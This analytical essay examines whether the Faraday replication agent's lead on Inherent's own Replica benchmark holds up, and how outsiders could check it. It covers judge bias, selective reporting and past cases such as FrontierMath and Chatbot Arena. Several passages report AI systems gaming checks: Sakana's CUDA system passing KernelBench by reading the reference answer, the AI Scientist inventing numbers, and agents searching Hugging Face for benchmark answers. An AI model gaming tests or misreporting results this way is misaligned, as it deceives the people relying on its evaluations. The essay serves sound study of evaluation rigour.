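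The 6% lead over Opus 4.8 is more vulnerable to bias in the judge, because Claude Code's runs contain no work by GPT-5.5 unless the experiment itself calls on that model. A small preference for GPT-5.5's code could account for some or all of the lead. Two results suggest that any such preference isn't very large. The judge scored Opus 4.8 above GPT-5.5 working alone, even though the preference would have favoured GPT-5.5. And when the untrained Qwen directed GPT-5.5, the judge ranked the results last, even though GPT-5.5 had written that code too.

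Neither sign rules out a bias of a few points, which would be enough to matter. The rubrics could also bias the scores in the opposite direction, since Opus 4.7 wrote them and might have described good work in terms that suit another Claude model. Rescoring the same runs with a judge from a third company would help show how much either effect matters, and would cost far less than repeating the experiments.

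## What can go wrong when a developer builds the test for its own system?

Building a test involves many small choices, and a developer usually makes them while watching how its own system performs, so it can bias the result without being dishonest. In Replica, the time limit, the marks for effort and the choice of opponents could all have helped Faraday more than its rivals. When outsiders checked earlier AI systems, they often found that the result was real but smaller than the headline number.

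### Choices that affect every agent

Falck and colleagues chose well-known papers so that human experts could rate the replications more easily. Well-regarded results are also more likely to hold up, which suits a test of ability. The researchers say a much larger set of papers would require judges that can recognise results that don't replicate.

The drawback is that models have probably read a lot about famous papers. Falck and colleagues accept this, but argue that it matters little because they are studying the process of replication. Nobody recorded how the original researchers worked, so no model can have learned it. Many of the original experiments also had very different time and computing budgets from Replica's.

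They are right about the dead ends and discarded attempts, but a model may have seen the finished code, which often contains details the paper leaves out. One of Replica's training papers, for example, introduced the AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system meant to automate research. Its code is open source, and *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) reports that 8,900 GitHub users had starred it by early 2025. A model that has memorized this code has less to work out, even if it still has to shrink the experiment to fit into an hour.

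Such memories probably raise all the agents' scores. They may help Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 most, because larger models tend to recall more facts, though Faraday can also draw on GPT-5.5's memory through its coding tool. The papers' fame is a reason to expect lower scores on obscure ones, but it probably doesn't explain Faraday's lead.

Falck and colleagues also disclose that they, or people they know, wrote some of the papers. The training set includes a 2021 paper on networks that learn how to learn, co-written by Louis Kirsch, and a 2019 paper on agents that learn to influence one another, co-written by Edward Hughes. An author knows details of an experiment that the paper omits, which could affect how they check a task. But the team used the same automatic process for every paper and gave all the agents the same tasks, so it is hard to see how this would favour Faraday.

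The faulty captions, in 17% of the tasks, are a more practical problem because they can lead an agent to try to reproduce the wrong figure. They were present for about 96% of Faraday's training, which probably held it back. Every agent had the same captions in the final comparison, so the errors could have favored Faraday only if some held-out captions were still wrong and Faraday had learned in training to trust the paper's text instead. Falck and colleagues don't report whether the 17% includes any held-out tasks.

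### Choices that could favour Faraday

Falck and colleagues kept the experiments short partly to fit more runs into training, and partly because they consider running quick, small experiments a valuable skill. Over about 53,000 training runs, Faraday could learn which experiments fit into 30 or 60 minutes on a fraction of a chip, while the systems it was compared with had no such practice.

The time limit also suits Faraday's harness, which keeps the whole run in one growing conversation and can't condense the older parts, so the run ends if the conversation gets too long. An hour's work fits into the 128,000 tokens that Faraday had during training. For the full-scale experiments, Falck and colleagues doubled the token limit and set the maximum time at eight hours, because that is roughly how long Faraday can work before the conversation fills up. Their tests therefore leave out longer replications,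 on which Faraday would probably run out of tokens.

A developer also decides what counts as success. In Replica, experimental effort makes up a fifth of the score, yet every agent reads in the task instructions that "finishing early is fine" once it has run out of productive ideas. Faraday's harness adds an instruction to keep going until the task is fully resolved, and Faraday's training rewarded effort directly. GPT-5.5 had neither that instruction nor that training, and it often stopped with most of the hour left.

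One of the sample rubrics does allow full marks for effort to an agent that gets a clean result quickly, checks it and stops. But someone who only wants a correct replication may not care how hard the agent worked, and leaving effort out could change the result. In an invented example, suppose Faraday leads Opus 4.8 by 0.10 on effort, by 0.05 on both visual fidelity and claim reproduction, and by nothing on the other two dimensions. Its overall lead is

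(0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.04

Excluding the effort dimension, the lead is 0.10 / 4, or 0.025. Falck and colleagues already have the scores to calculate this for the held-out tasks, but they published the breakdown by dimension only for the training tasks.

A developer also chooses which systems to compare with its own, and Inherent chose general-purpose coding agents. Falck and colleagues name AutoReproduce and Paper2Code, which both aim to turn papers into working code or experiments, as the earlier projects closest to their own. A system built for this purpose and running on Opus 4.8 might have done better than Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, but Falck and colleagues didn't test one.

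### When to stop and which number to lead with

Training produces many versions of a model, and the developer picks one. Falck and colleagues don't give a rule for when to stop training. This matters if a developer tries several versions on the held-out tasks and reports the best, because the winner is likely to have been lucky as well as good. If k versions are equally good and luck shifts each score independently, the best score will on average be

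true score + c × σ

where σ is the typical size of the shift and c grows with k. For five versions, c is about 1.16. If luck typically moves a version's average on Replica by 0.01, picking the best of five adds about 0.012.

That is small compared with Faraday's lead, and nothing in the paper suggests that Falck and colleagues chose the final version this way. They did run at least one earlier version on the held-out tasks to see how it worked with a stronger coding tool, but possibly after training had finished. For the two studies with human experts, they fixed the rule for selecting runs before collecting any rankings, which rules out this kind of picking.

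The developer also chooses which result readers see first. The paper's introduction reports Faraday's win on 73% of "in-distribution ML tasks" before its win on 60% of the held-out tasks. The "in-distribution" tasks are the same ones Faraday was trained on, and its rivals had no such training. In machine learning, the term usually describes new examples of the same kind as the training data.

Elsewhere in the paper, Falck and colleagues identify these tasks as the training split, and their abstract mentions only the held-out result. But a reader who takes the 73% from the introduction could easily mistake it for a test result.

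### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics chip, such as multiplying two matrices. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing them. In *The AI CUDA Engineer* (20 February 2025), Lange, Prasad and colleagues presented a Sakana AI system that turns code written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, into faster kernels. They tested it on the 250 tasks of KernelBench, which Sakana hadn't built. On 186 tasks, the system's kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times. For a few operations, the reported speed-up was 50 times or more.

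Sakana drew attention with a much larger claim, reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). By 24 February, when that article was updated, outsiders had failed to confirm the speed-ups, and Sakana had admitted that its system had found a way around the correctness check. The newsletter Import AI (2025) credits a Twitter user who had examined some of the kernels.

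The loophole was in how the test compared answers. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) explains that KernelBench ran the correct reference program before the agent's kernel, so the kernel could pick up the reference program's answer. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes an extreme version in which the kernel does nothing and therefore runs very fast. The checker looks for the kernel's output in memory, finds the correct answer left by the reference program and passes the kernel.

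Seven months later, Sakana published a revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). On 200 of the KernelBench tasks, its system's average speed-up fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times when the researchers left out the tasks with exploitable flaws. Since 1 means no speed-up, about three-quarters of the apparent gain disappeared. The updated system used newer models, so the 1.49 isn't a direct correction of the February figures. Sakana AI's announcement page now shows the revised paper's title and abstract.

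Leading with the largest speed-ups made the problem worse, because a kernel that skips the work will be among the fastest. A few such kernels can also inflate the average. If 95 kernels are 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch and five appear 100 times as fast because they skip the work, the average speed-up is 6.1 times, but the median is still 1.2. Replica's scores can't exceed 1, so a few false results couldn't inflate Faraday's average nearly as much. Its judge also reads the agent's code, and would be more likely than KernelBench's checker to notice a program that does nothing.

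Sakana made this mistake even though it used an outside benchmark. Others found it quickly, partly because anyone could test the more than 17,000 kernels that the company had released and described as verified. Inherent's announcement of Faraday doesn't link to a comparable release.

### Sakana's AI Scientist

Sakana had made an even broader claim in 2024, saying that its AI Scientist could take machine-learning research from the idea to the finished paper for about $15 per paper, with no human help after the initial preparation. Beel and colleagues tested this by having it look for ways to reduce the energy used by recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products.

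Beel and colleagues first had to do substantial preparation, writing a working experiment in a special format and supplying two starting ideas. The system then proposed ten more ideas and labelled some well-established techniques as novel. Five of the twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. One experiment meant to save energy had higher reported accuracy but used more computing power. Several of the finished papers contained invented numbers.

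The claim about cost held up, as Beel and colleagues put the cost of a paper at $6 to $15, plus 3.5 hours of human work. Cost was easy to define and measure, but the claim of automated research depended on what counted as preparation, novelty and a finished paper. Inherent's claim that Faraday brings "greater scientific rigour" is closer to the claim of automated research.

The evaluation also had limits. It covered one research topic and one language model, GPT-4o, and a third-year undergraduate did the set-up and coding. Someone with more experience might have got better results from the system. Sakana had acknowledged "occasional flaws" and described other limitations in its paper, but readers of its announcement would probably have expected a more reliable system.

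### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Although the models' developers don't run it, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. They analysed data from about 2 million comparisons and found that Meta had tested 27 versions privately in the month before it released Llama 4.

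To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap could easily be chance, but a company that published only the higher score would still have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

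The formula for picking the best version gives a rough estimate of how much entering more versions could inflate a score. A margin of error of 20 points corresponds to a σ of about 10. With 27 versions, c is about 2.0, so the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so part of the gain from choosing among them would have reflected a better model.

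Singh and colleagues disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models was appearing less often than rival models. However, their test with identical models doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of Cohere. They recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to a small number of private versions, such as three at a time.

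A developer faces the same temptation when it tests on its own benchmark. Singh and colleagues could find traces of the private models in Chatbot Arena's voting data, but if a developer runs 27 versions on its own benchmark and publishes one result, outsiders may have no data showing the other 26.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and reported that it scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The research institute Epoch AI had built the benchmark, so it looked like an outside test. In January 2025, a dispute broke out over OpenAI's role in the benchmark. Meyer (2025) covered the dispute for *Fortune* in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

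Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI also had the solutions, except those to a set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still preparing. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the arrangement, and Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal it. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI's lead mathematician couldn't vouch for the o3 score until the set of 50 was ready.

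OpenAI had the solutions, but that doesn't mean it trained on them. Even a developer that keeps the problems out of training can use them to decide which version or settings work best. Like anyone who builds a test, Inherent had similar access with Replica, since it had all the held-out papers and their missing figures.

In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%, as Gülen (2025) reported for Dataconomy. Differences in how the model was tested, or in the model itself, may explain the gap. OpenAI's chief research officer had said that the higher score came from settings that let the model use a lot of computing power, and the released model may have differed from the one OpenAI tested. OpenAI had also published a lower score that matched Epoch AI's result, but had led with the higher one.

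A smaller model, o3-mini, showed a similar gap. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's score of 32%, obtained with a prompt to use Python, with Epoch AI's 11%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI may have used a better harness or more computing power, but couldn't see enough of OpenAI's method to be sure. A developer usually knows how to get the best from its own model, and an outsider may not, so the lower score isn't necessarily more accurate. In the Faraday comparison, the risk is that Opus 4.8's score is too low, because Inherent had much less reason to find good settings for Opus 4.8 than for Faraday.

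### The case for building your own test

New abilities often have no suitable test. PaperBench, for instance, was too small to train Faraday on. But a developer that needs its own training tasks may not need its own final test. Falck and colleagues write that PaperBench and similar benchmarks present their tasks very differently from Replica, and that training on a wider range of tasks might make an agent general enough to attempt them. This is a fair reason not to have a PaperBench score yet, but it also suggests that Faraday's skill may be fairly specific to Replica's format.

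Developers also learn how their systems cheat, which helps them write better tests. After its embarrassment with KernelBench, Sakana built its own benchmark, robust-kbench, which runs each kernel with several kinds of input and starting conditions so that a kernel can't pass by fitting one case. As a similar precaution, Replica's judge can look through earlier versions of the work and spot shortcuts like the hand-built network in the rectangular-pulse task.

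But experience doesn't make a test secure. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab reports that even after it fixes known loopholes in KernelBench, models find new ones, which are often harder to spot. The same could happen with Replica, and Inherent would have less incentive than a competitor to look for loopholes that Faraday was using.

Builders sometimes publish results that go against their own interests. The CORE-Bench team, for example, reported that Claude Code had beaten the team's own harness. In 2026, Alizadeh and colleagues checked the team's claim that agents had solved the benchmark and found that it held up, at least for the social-science papers in their original form.

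Inherent also published unusually detailed information about its test. The paper includes the full instructions for the agents and the human experts, three randomly chosen rubrics, the stages of training, and the tasks in both human studies. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that Faraday failed to replicate several results they believe to be sound, and they warn readers not to treat its failures as evidence against a paper. Most of the weaknesses described here are known only because Falck and colleagues reported them.

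Disclosing a developer's role in a benchmark lets readers allow for possible bias, but it doesn't remove the bias. Epoch AI now states on its FrontierMath page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Readers who see an OpenAI score still can't tell how much difference that access made.

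## What would an independent check have to do?

In an independent check, people outside Inherent would choose the tasks, run all the agents and decide how to grade their work. As of 5 December 2026, no such test of Faraday was known, and nobody was known to have released what outsiders would need to run one.

### What outsiders can get

The announcement by Falck and colleagues doesn't link to Faraday's weights or to Replica's tasks, rubrics or runs. On 22 August 2026, their paper's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, listed no linked models, datasets or demos. Both records date from August, so they don't rule out a later release.

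Some outsiders have looked at Faraday's work, namely the experts in the two ranking studies and four authors of replicated papers. But Inherent did the runs and chose which ones those outsiders saw.

Inherent could keep a release small by publishing only the small set of weights it added to Qwen3.6-27B, the harness and the script that calls the coding tool. For most checks, it could instead let testers use Faraday over the internet. The tasks are harder to release because each contains a paper that may be under copyright. Inherent could publish the list of papers, the captions and the position of each deleted figure, so that outsiders could make the files themselves.

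### Six checks, from weakest to strongest

| Check | What Inherent would have to supply | Doubt it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the existing runs with another judge | Files and logs of the runs, deleted figures, rubrics | Faraday's lead may come from GPT-5.5's preferences as a judge |
| Rerun the agents on the same tasks | Faraday, its harness, the tasks and the judge's instructions | The scores may come from luck or a mistake in the test |
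| Have experts blindly rank a random sample | The runs, or the means to make new ones | The judge may be wrong in ordinary cases |
| Tune the rivals with equal effort | The training tasks, the judge's instructions and the harness | Inherent may have set up the rivals less well than Faraday |
| Write new hidden tasks | Faraday and its harness | The result may depend on the papers Inherent chose |
| Use someone else's benchmark | Faraday and its harness, with help adapting them | Faraday's skill may be specific to Replica's format and scoring |

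The order is rough, because a stronger check doesn't replace all the weaker ones. For example, a good PaperBench score wouldn't show whether Inherent had tested Opus 4.8 fairly on Replica.

Regrading the existing runs requires no new experiments. Three agents each made eight runs on each of 68 held-out tasks, for a total of 1,632 runs. At ten minutes per run, a new judge would need 272 hours, and a tester could spread that work over many machines. The judge should come from a company other than OpenAI or Anthropic. A person, or failing that another model, should rewrite the rubrics.

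A less accurate judge shrinks every gap between models, so a smaller lead for Faraday under the new judge wouldn't prove that it had learned to score well with GPT-5.5 in particular. The gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is a useful comparison because neither model trained on Replica's judge. If that gap fell by a fifth while Faraday's lead over Opus 4.8 fell by four-fifths, less accurate grading could explain a fall of a fifth in Faraday's lead, but the rest would point to bias in the original judge.

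A rerun would show whether someone else operating the agents gets scores similar to Inherent's. Luck should have little effect on an agent's average over 544 runs. If repeated runs on the same task typically differ from their average by 0.2, the agent's average has a standard error of 0.2/√544, or about 0.009. Two such averages should then differ by less than about 0.024 in 95% of cases. If Faraday scored 0.05 lower in a rerun, that would suggest a difference in the set-up or an error.

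The hardware for this is cheap. Each agent would need 544 runs of an hour each on a seventh of a chip, or about 78 chip-hours. Fees for the commercial models would be higher, at $5,440 per agent assuming $10 per run. Testers could record the actual fees to show whether Faraday costs more or less than GPT-5.5 alone. They would have to start before OpenAI withdraws or changes GPT-5.5.

### How many expert rankings are enough?

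Experts could settle whether Faraday's replications are better in ordinary cases, provided that someone picks the cases at random and there are enough of them. The number depends on how strongly experts prefer Faraday. If they prefer it in a share p of comparisons, the number of independent comparisons needed is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(p × (1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that a test of two equally good agents would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%, which means that the test would detect a real preference of this size 80% of the time. For a true preference of 60%,

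n = (0.980 + 0.412)² / 0.01 ≈ 194

| True preference for Faraday | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

Inherent's second study had 41 rankings, so even with randomly chosen cases it would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 60% preference. Because the judge chose the cases, adding more cases chosen the same way wouldn't help.

Each ranking of three runs compares Faraday with both rivals, so 194 rankings would be enough for both questions. They would cost £29,100 before bonuses at the £150 per task that Inherent paid. That is little for a company that launched with $50 million, but a lot for many university groups.

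The real number may be higher because experts disagree. Suppose Faraday's run is truly better in 60% of pairs, and each expert identifies the better run 77% of the time, the rate that would explain how often experts agreed with one another in Inherent's first study. An expert would then prefer Faraday in

0.60 × 0.77 + 0.40 × 0.23 = 0.554

or about 55% of comparisons. Detecting that takes about 670 comparisons instead of 194. The first study used contentious tasks, so experts would probably do better on a random sample. Asking several experts to rank the same runs and combining their answers would also reduce the noise, though at a higher cost per task.

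The comparisons also need to be independent. There are only 68 held-out tasks, so 194 rankings would mean nearly three per task. If a task happens to suit Faraday, three rankings of that task will probably all favour Faraday, and so provide less information than rankings of three different tasks.

Keeping the experts blind takes more than removing the agents' names. In Inherent's studies, the experts could read a log of each run, and Faraday's log contains requests to a separate coding agent. An expert who has seen a few logs might guess which runs came from the same agent, or recognise Faraday from the published description. One solution is to have experts first rank the runs using only the figure, code and write-up, and then read the logs and say whether they would change the ranking. Testers would then have one ranking that the logs couldn't have influenced and another that takes into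 account any cheating found in them.

### What 60% of 68 tasks means

Faraday outscored both rivals on 60% of the held-out tasks, or about 41 of 68. How impressive that is depends on how often it would outscore both by chance.

| If Faraday had no real advantage | Expected wins | Chance of 41 or more |
|---|---|---|
| All three agents are equally good | 23 of 68 | About 1 in 200,000 |
| Faraday and Opus 4.8 are equally good, and GPT-5.5 never comes first | 34 of 68 | About 6% |

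If the three agents were equally good, Faraday would have a one-third chance of coming first, and luck would not be a plausible explanation for 41 wins. But if GPT-5.5 is so weak that it never wins, and Faraday and Opus 4.8 are equally good, Faraday's chance is one-half, and 41 wins could easily be luck. The count is therefore strong evidence that the three agents aren't equally good, but by itself it doesn't show that Faraday is better than Opus 4.8.

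The truth is probably somewhere in between, since GPT-5.5 presumably came first on some tasks. Faraday may also have beaten Opus 4.8 on some of those, so it has at least 41 wins against Opus 4.8 alone, and possibly more. With 43 wins, the result would be significant at the 5% level. Anyone with the 68 pairs of average scores could quickly count these wins. They could also run a more sensitive test that uses the size of each win, since a lead of 0.2 is stronger evidence than a lead of 0.01.

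These calculations treat every task as independent, but some tasks share a paper. The held-out tasks include two figures from the paper on GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model. An agent that can't obtain suitable weather data will probably do badly on both, so the second figure adds less information than a figure from a different paper would.

A standard correction divides the number of tasks by

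1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of tasks per paper and ρ measures how similar the results are within a paper, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Replica averages 3.1 tasks per paper. If that holds for the held-out tasks and ρ is 0.3, the divisor is 1.63, and the 68 tasks are worth about 42 independent ones. If ρ is 1, they are worth only 22, roughly the number of papers.

With 42 effective tasks, the margin of error on the 60% grows from about 12 points to 15. Luck still couldn't plausibly explain the result if all three agents were equally good. But the chance of doing this well against one equally good rival roughly doubles, from 6% to about 12%. Testers who can prepare 68 new tasks should therefore take one figure from each of 68 papers, even though taking several figures from one paper is less work.

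### Giving the rivals a fair chance

*GameReplica: A Benchmark for Black-Box Visual Game Replication* (2026) shows how much a rival's set-up can affect its score. Agents have to rebuild a game from how it looks and behaves, without its code. One model, apparently Opus 4.8, scored between 52.4 and 67.4 for how closely its version matched the original, depending on which of five harnesses it used. That 15-point range is much larger than Faraday's lead on Replica, whichever way one reads the 6%.

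Claude Code gave the highest score of the five, which somewhat supports Inherent's decision to run Opus 4.8 in it. But a harness that suits rebuilding games may not be the best one for scientific experiments.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness in *GameReplica*. The best and worst models were 63.8 points apart, though that range includes some very weak models. When two models are as close as Faraday and Opus 4.8 are on Replica, a change of harness could reverse their order. The weaker harnesses also gave more variable results on difficult games, so testers using those harnesses would need more runs to measure an agent's average.

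Equal effort could mean giving each team the same budget and the same 242 training tasks to improve its agent before the final test. A team that knows Claude well could write instructions for Opus 4.8, choose a harness and try a separate coding agent. The teams would have to stop making changes before they saw any of the final tasks.

Training would still be unequal. Inherent put Faraday through 53,000 runs. Doing the same with a larger open-weight model would cost $265,000, assuming $5 per run, which few outsiders could afford. Improving the rivals' instructions and harnesses would be far cheaper and would show whether Faraday beats a well-prepared general-purpose agent.

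### New tasks and other people's benchmarks

To rule out contamination, an outside group could use Inherent's method to make tasks from papers published after every model's training data ended. The tasks should draw on machine-learning papers, which Replica's held-out set lacks, and on some obscure papers as well as famous ones.

The check should include a few papers whose results careful human replicators couldn't confirm, to test whether agents report a mismatch honestly. Replica doesn't deliberately include such papers.

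Keeping the tasks secret is especially difficult with Faraday. If testers use it through Inherent's servers, Inherent can see the tasks. If they run the weights on their own machines, Faraday still sends instructions to GPT-5.5 through OpenAI. The testers would need both companies to agree not to keep the tasks or train on them, and using each set of tasks only once would be safest.

Publishing Replica in full would let anyone look for errors, but would also expose the deleted figures and rubrics to future agents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton, reports that some agents searched Hugging Face for a benchmark instead of solving its tasks. Inherent could limit this exposure by publishing only the 242 training tasks and giving the 68 held-out ones to a trusted tester.

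An existing benchmark from another group removes Inherent's influence over the format and the marking as well as the papers. PaperBench is the obvious choice, but it has only 20 papers. Suppose two agents' scores on the same paper typically differ from their average difference by 0.25. The smallest difference that a test with 80% power could detect is then about

2.8 × 0.25 / √20 = 0.16

or 16 percentage points. A lead of six points would probably go unnoticed. With the 93 tasks in PaperBenchX, the figure falls to about seven points. Several runs per paper would lower both numbers somewhat, but wouldn't make up for a small number of papers.

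*PAPERBENCHX* would also be a much harder test of whether Faraday's skill carries over, because its tasks span 12 research areas and ten specialist software environments. Faraday might fail some of the longer tasks only because its conversation reaches the length limit. Testers could let it condense the older parts of the conversation, but they would then be testing a modified system.

A low score would therefore be hard to interpret without a comparison, so testers should run GPT-5.5 alone, the untrained Qwen directing GPT-5.5, and Faraday directing GPT-5.5. If Faraday did better than the untrained Qwen but worse than GPT-5.5 alone, its training would have carried over to the new benchmark, but not enough to make it useful there. If Faraday beat both, that would be the best evidence yet that Inherent had taught it something general about replication.

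### Standards for agent benchmarks

Independent testers can use the checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which covers tasks, scoring and reporting. An agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability being tested, and should pass only if it has completed the task. The report should include the benchmark's known flaws and the uncertainty in its scores.

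Simple tests can reveal serious problems in a benchmark. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing would score 38%, because some of the tasks were impossible and leaving the database unchanged counted as the right answer. They estimate that such flaws can make scores wrong by up to 100% in relative terms.

The same idea would suit Replica. Testers could submit an empty folder, a plausible figure that isn't based on any experiment, and an honest account of an experiment that failed. The scores would show how many marks an agent can get without replicating anything, and whether the judge scores the honest account higher than the made-up figure.

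Replica meets some of the checklist's demands, such as testing the judge and disclosing known weaknesses, but falls short on openness.

*Measuring What Matters* (2025), by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, gives broader advice on construct validity. Their review of 445 language model benchmarks found that only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. They recommend, among other things, defining the ability before building the test and checking that the tasks represent it. Replica's score averages the replication of a claim and good scientific practice, so following this advice would mean deciding whether it measures one of these or both.

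Checklists mostly assess how someone built and described a benchmark. A developer can follow every item and still tune its own system more carefully than the competing systems it tests, so a checklist doesn't replace a test by outsiders.

### Who does this work, and who pays?

The Princeton team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard probably comes closest to such an independent check. It runs agents from different developers on the same benchmarks and records their costs and actions. In 2025, it reported 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 per run. Hour-long runs with GPT-5.5 at high effort would cost more. Foundations and the university fund the work.

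METR, an American non-profit, measures how well AI agents can do long tasks, including AI research, and has compared them with human experts. It relies on donations and says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some have given it free access to models and computing credits. The UK AI Security Institute is a taxpayer-funded part of the British government. It tests models from leading companies, sometimes before release, but concentrates on serious risks, so a small agent that replicates figures may not be a priority.

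Epoch AI runs its own tests of leading models and publishes the results. Its money comes from grants and commissioned work, some of it for AI companies. The Center for Open Science has the most experience with replication. DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded the Center's SCORE programme, which shows that such work can attract public money and can require hundreds of researchers. The Center also runs a website where researchers can register a study plan before they collect data. Testers of Faraday could use it to commit in advance to the number of comparisons and the rule for choosing tasks.

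None of these arrangements removes every conflict of interest. An evaluator that depends on companies for early access may hesitate to embarrass them, and one known for criticising exaggerated claims may be too eager to find more of them. Academic groups often test agents on benchmarks they built themselves, as the Princeton team does with CORE-Bench.

Letting others repeat the work helps more than disclosing an interest does. Schwartz and colleagues, who disclosed a link to Anthropic, also describe their workflow for checking economics papers as open source, so a reader who distrusts the results can rerun the checks. Faraday's testers could also publish their runs and grades once they no longer need to keep the tasks secret.

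The terms of access matter as much as the money. Inherent should be able to check that the testers have set Faraday up properly, but it shouldn't see the hidden tasks beforehand or be able to veto publication. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had commissioned the FrontierMath problems, which is a good reason to agree on these terms in writing before the first run.
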